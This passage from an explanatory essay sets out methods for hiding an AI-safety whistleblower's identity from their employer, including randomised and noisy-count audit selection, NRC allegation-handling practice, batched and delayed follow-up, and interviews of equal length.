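The hardest case for this method is when Maya's report is the only one. Without it, her company's chance of an audit is 10%. With it, the chance is (1 − p) + p/10. The difference is 0.9(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.1, so p must be at least 89%. The auditor then misses the most-reported company at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if the auditor ignored the reports.

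More reports don't help, because the method treats a lead of one report the same as a lead of 100. It has to be random enough to hide a single report, and it stays that random when 100 people report the same company.

The 89% is a minimum. Richter and Kusner prove that about 99% is enough to meet the guarantee for any number of audits. At that level, the auditor would miss the most-reported company about 89% of the time. The protection doesn't weaken over time because the auditor resets a company's count to zero after auditing it, so old reports stop influencing its choices.

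### Adding noise to the report counts

Richter and Kusner's alternative is to randomise the counts instead of the choice:

1. Keep a running count for each organisation of the reports received since its last audit.
2. Add random noise to each count.
3. Audit the organisation with the highest noisy count.
4. Reset that organisation's count and start again with new noise.

One report barely changes a noisy count, but a large lead overcomes the noise.

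A report stays in the count at every decision until the next audit, so it can influence many choices. If the auditor added unrelated noise each time, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 126 reports to protect Maya over 1,000 decisions at δ = 0.1. Richter and Kusner need much less noise because their method carries over part of the earlier noise. Each decision adds new noise with a standard deviation (σ) of about 7.2 reports, and the standard deviation of the total noise on any count never exceeds about 13. For 100 decisions σ is 6.3, so a longer programme needs only slightly more noise. Halving δ strengthens privacy but doubles the noise.

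If the most-reported of C organisations leads all the others by at least g reports, the chance of missing it is at most

(C − 1) × Φ(−g / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Strictly, g is the lead after adding the noise left over from earlier decisions. At the first decision there isn't any, so g is the true lead. The table gives approximate results for that decision, with ten organisations, nine of which have equal counts.

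| Lead of the most-reported organisation | Chance of auditing it with noisy counts | With simple randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 12% | 20% at most |
| 3 reports | 18% | 20% at most |
| 10 reports | 47% | 20% at most |
| 23 reports | 93% | 20% at most |

If nobody has audited any of the ten for a long time, reaching 93% takes a lead of about 42 reports because of the accumulated noise.

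In simulations with 5 to 200 organisations, noisy counts produced fewer mistakes as the most-reported organisation's lead grew, while simple randomisation hardly improved. Richter and Kusner also simulated 1,000 audit decisions about 50 organisations, one of which attracted reports at five times the rate of the others. Noisy counts did nearly as well as always auditing the most-reported organisation, and much better than simple randomisation. But the simulated auditor received about 10,800 reports, and the researchers couldn't get data from a real auditor.

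A regulator of frontier AI companies would have far fewer reports to work with. AIWI's whole collection of cases from AI and big technology companies contains sixteen anonymous reports. If one of ten companies had two or three more reports than the next, using the noisy counts to identify it would be little better than choosing at random.

### When the manager can make threats

Economists had already studied random intervention as a defence against intimidation. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model a game between a principal, an agent and a monitor. In a company, these could be head office, a manager who may be misbehaving, and an employee who sees what the manager does. The manager can threaten to punish the employee if head office intervenes.

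If head office intervenes only after a report, the employee can avoid punishment by staying silent, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. If head office intervenes 70% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one, reporting raises the employee's risk of punishment by 40 percentage points instead of 100. To keep the threat credible, the manager would also have to punish a silent employee 30% of the time.

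Chassang and Padró i Miquel's economic model depends on what people want and how they respond to threats. Richter and Kusner assume nothing about motives, and their limit holds whatever the company believed beforehand. Their analysis also covers many organisations and a long series of audits, while the economic model has one manager and one employee. Richter and Kusner describe the earlier approach as randomising each report on submission to protect against an untrusted auditor. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's game, however, the principal receives the employee's message and adjusts its response.

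There is some evidence that deniability makes employees more willing to speak up. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a complaint on file didn't prove that the worker had made one. The researchers then corrected the totals for the false complaints.

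| Type of harassment | Reporting rate with direct questions | Increase with automatic false complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |

These are large effects, though a harassment survey is very different from a safety report that triggers an audit. Boudreau and colleagues also explain why the randomization should be built into the survey. If workers roll a die and are supposed to answer "yes" on certain numbers, nervous workers can ignore the die and answer "no", which makes a "yes" incriminating again.

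### What the guarantee leaves out

The δ/2 limit applies to how often the company guesses correctly. After a particular audit, the company's suspicion can rise by more than δ/2. With ten companies, no other reports and simple randomisation at 89%, an audit of Maya's company is twice as likely if she reported (20% against 10%). If the company initially put the chance of a report at 20%, an audit would raise its estimate to 33%. Its best guess would still be that nobody reported, so its accuracy wouldn't improve, but managers would have a stronger suspicion that they might act on. Without randomisation, the audit would raise the estimate to 71%.

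The guarantee also applies to each report separately, so if Maya sends five, the limit on the company's gain grows from 5 percentage points to 25. The auditor could restore the original limit by setting δ to 0.02, but that would make the noise about five times larger. The auditor should at least avoid counting her replies to follow-up questions as new reports.

Counting reports is a crude way to choose whom to audit, because ten complaints about paperwork would outrank one about a model that helps people make biological weapons.

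Richter and Kusner's method also depends on the auditor keeping the reports secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy, *Management of Allegations* (2024), instructs staff to protect the identity of people who report but lists eight grounds for disclosing it, including a court order, a freedom-of-information request and an investigation of wrongdoing. Under similar rules, an AI regulator could expose Maya no matter how it chose its audits, unless she had reported without giving her name.

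The guarantee protects only the choice of which company to audit, so an inspector can still expose Maya with the first question. Richter and Kusner warn that it doesn't protect against access-log leaks, overly narrow audits, or retaliation based on other information.

### Routine audits and wider requests

An audit that would have happened anyway gives no clue that someone reported. If a regulator audits all ten companies every quarter, the choice of company reveals nothing (δ = 0), even without randomness, but the regulator needs enough staff for 40 audits a year. For frontier AI, with few companies and few reports, auditing every company on a schedule would probably work better than noisy counts.

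During the audit, the regulator still has to hide what it is looking for. The NRC procedure *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002) tells inspectors to make an inspection prompted by an allegation resemble a routine one. They should start near the subject of the allegation, but not too near, and examine the surrounding area as well. The inspection report shouldn't mention an allegation. If the company asks whether there was one, the inspector replies that they can't discuss it. Inspectors must give the same reply on routine inspections, because if they normally said there was no allegation, a refusal to answer would reveal that there was one.

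If a regulator asks for extra records to hide the fact that someone made a report, the request must be broad enough to fool people who know what the company did. Suppose Maya's company ran 600 safety tests in March and buried the result of one. The regulator asks for 20 results, the buried one and 19 chosen at random. The list looks random to an outsider, but the manager who buried the result will see it there. A random list of 20 would include that result only about 3% of the time, so it is 30 times as likely to appear if someone reported it than if the list were random.

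Asking for all 600 results removes that clue, and language models can help the regulator read them. But if the regulator asks for a full month of results only when somebody has reported a problem in that month, the choice of month is still a clue. The safest request is one that every company receives every month. Companies would reasonably object to the cost, and to giving a regulator so many confidential documents.

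### Delayed and batched follow-up

If the regulator acts within days, the company only has to check who did something unusual that week. Suppose 15 people knew about the failed test, and each of the 14 who didn't report it has a 10% chance in any week of doing something that looks suspicious, such as downloading results late at night. A search of one week would find Maya and one or two of the others, while a search of 12 weeks would find Maya and about ten others. More people may also hear about the test in the meantime, adding to the possible sources.

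The delay between a report and the audit it prompts should vary. If the regulator always waits 30 days, the company can count back from the audit to find the date of the report. The regulator can avoid this by making the delay random or by starting all its follow-up on the first day of each quarter. With quarterly batches, the company learns only that any report probably arrived in the previous quarter.

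Some regulators could build a delay into their existing timetables. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, the NRC aims to resolve allegations within 180 days. But a dangerous model may stay in use while the regulator waits, and a company that deletes its logs after 90 days may destroy the evidence. A standing rule that companies must keep their test records for several years would reduce the risk of losing evidence without revealing that anyone had made a report.

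Batching is different from an allegation escrow, which waits for several people to report the same problem. Boudreau and colleagues found that only 8% of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had a second. If knowledge of safety failures is as rarely shared, waiting for another report would usually mean never acting. Delay also can't protect a reporter who was the only person who knew about the problem.

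### Interviews of equal length

Interviews let a source speak to the regulator in person while colleagues do the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider staff interviews as a way to check that AI developers follow agreed rules. They say interviews are relatively simple and have precedents, but that it is unclear how well they work because people involved in a violation might lie without getting caught.

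Calendars and badge records show the employer who went into the interview room and for how long. If 14 interviews last 20 minutes and Maya's lasts 90, the company will suspect her. If the regulator gives all 15 people 45 minutes, however much they have to say, the company can't use the length of the interviews to identify her. The interviews take just over 11 hours in total, which is less of a burden than most of the other precautions, although some will include half an hour of conversation that isn't useful to the investigation.

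The regulator also has to choose the 15 by a rule that doesn't depend on the report. Interviewing only the people who knew about the failed test would show the company what the report was about, so the regulator would do better to interview everyone in the department. Under the NRC procedure, inspectors should interview as many relevant staff as possible, preferably one at a time, and include the source only if a routine inspection would have included them.

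An inspector's questions can still reveal who made the report. If the inspector asks Maya general questions in the morning and asks Ben about a deleted test run in the afternoon, Ben may tell his manager, who can see that Maya was interviewed before him. Inspectors can avoid this by asking everyone the same written questions and saving follow-ups until they have interviewed everyone. They also need to interview people without a company lawyer present, or Maya will probably say nothing.

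An interviewer who doesn't know who the source is can't treat that person differently, which may help keep them hidden. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes keeping the interviewer unaware as the NRC's normal practice, although the NRC's procedure also allows an inspector to meet the source away from the site, travelling in a private or rental car instead of a government one. The drawback of not knowing is that the inspector may not realise that a question points to the source.

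### Dangers that can't wait

If an employee reports that her company will release a dangerous model on Friday, the regulator can't wait for the next quarterly audit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires an immediate response to an "overriding safety issue", and its inspection procedure allows managers to send an inspector before settling questions of confidentiality. An AI regulator would need a similar exception. But if it makes unscheduled visits only after urgent reports, every such visit reveals to the company that someone filed a report.

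The regulator could hide some of these visits by also making unscheduled visits at random. But if it normally visited each company once a year, the chance of a visit in any given week would be about 2%, so one in the week of a disputed launch would still look suspicious. A better disguise would be to require every company to submit its full test results before every launch and answer questions about them. The regulator could then ask Maya's company about the failed test during a review that was due anyway.

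If neither is possible, the regulator can warn Maya through the channel's anonymous inbox before it acts. That would give her time to see a lawyer and to tell the regulator which of its planned questions only she could have prompted.
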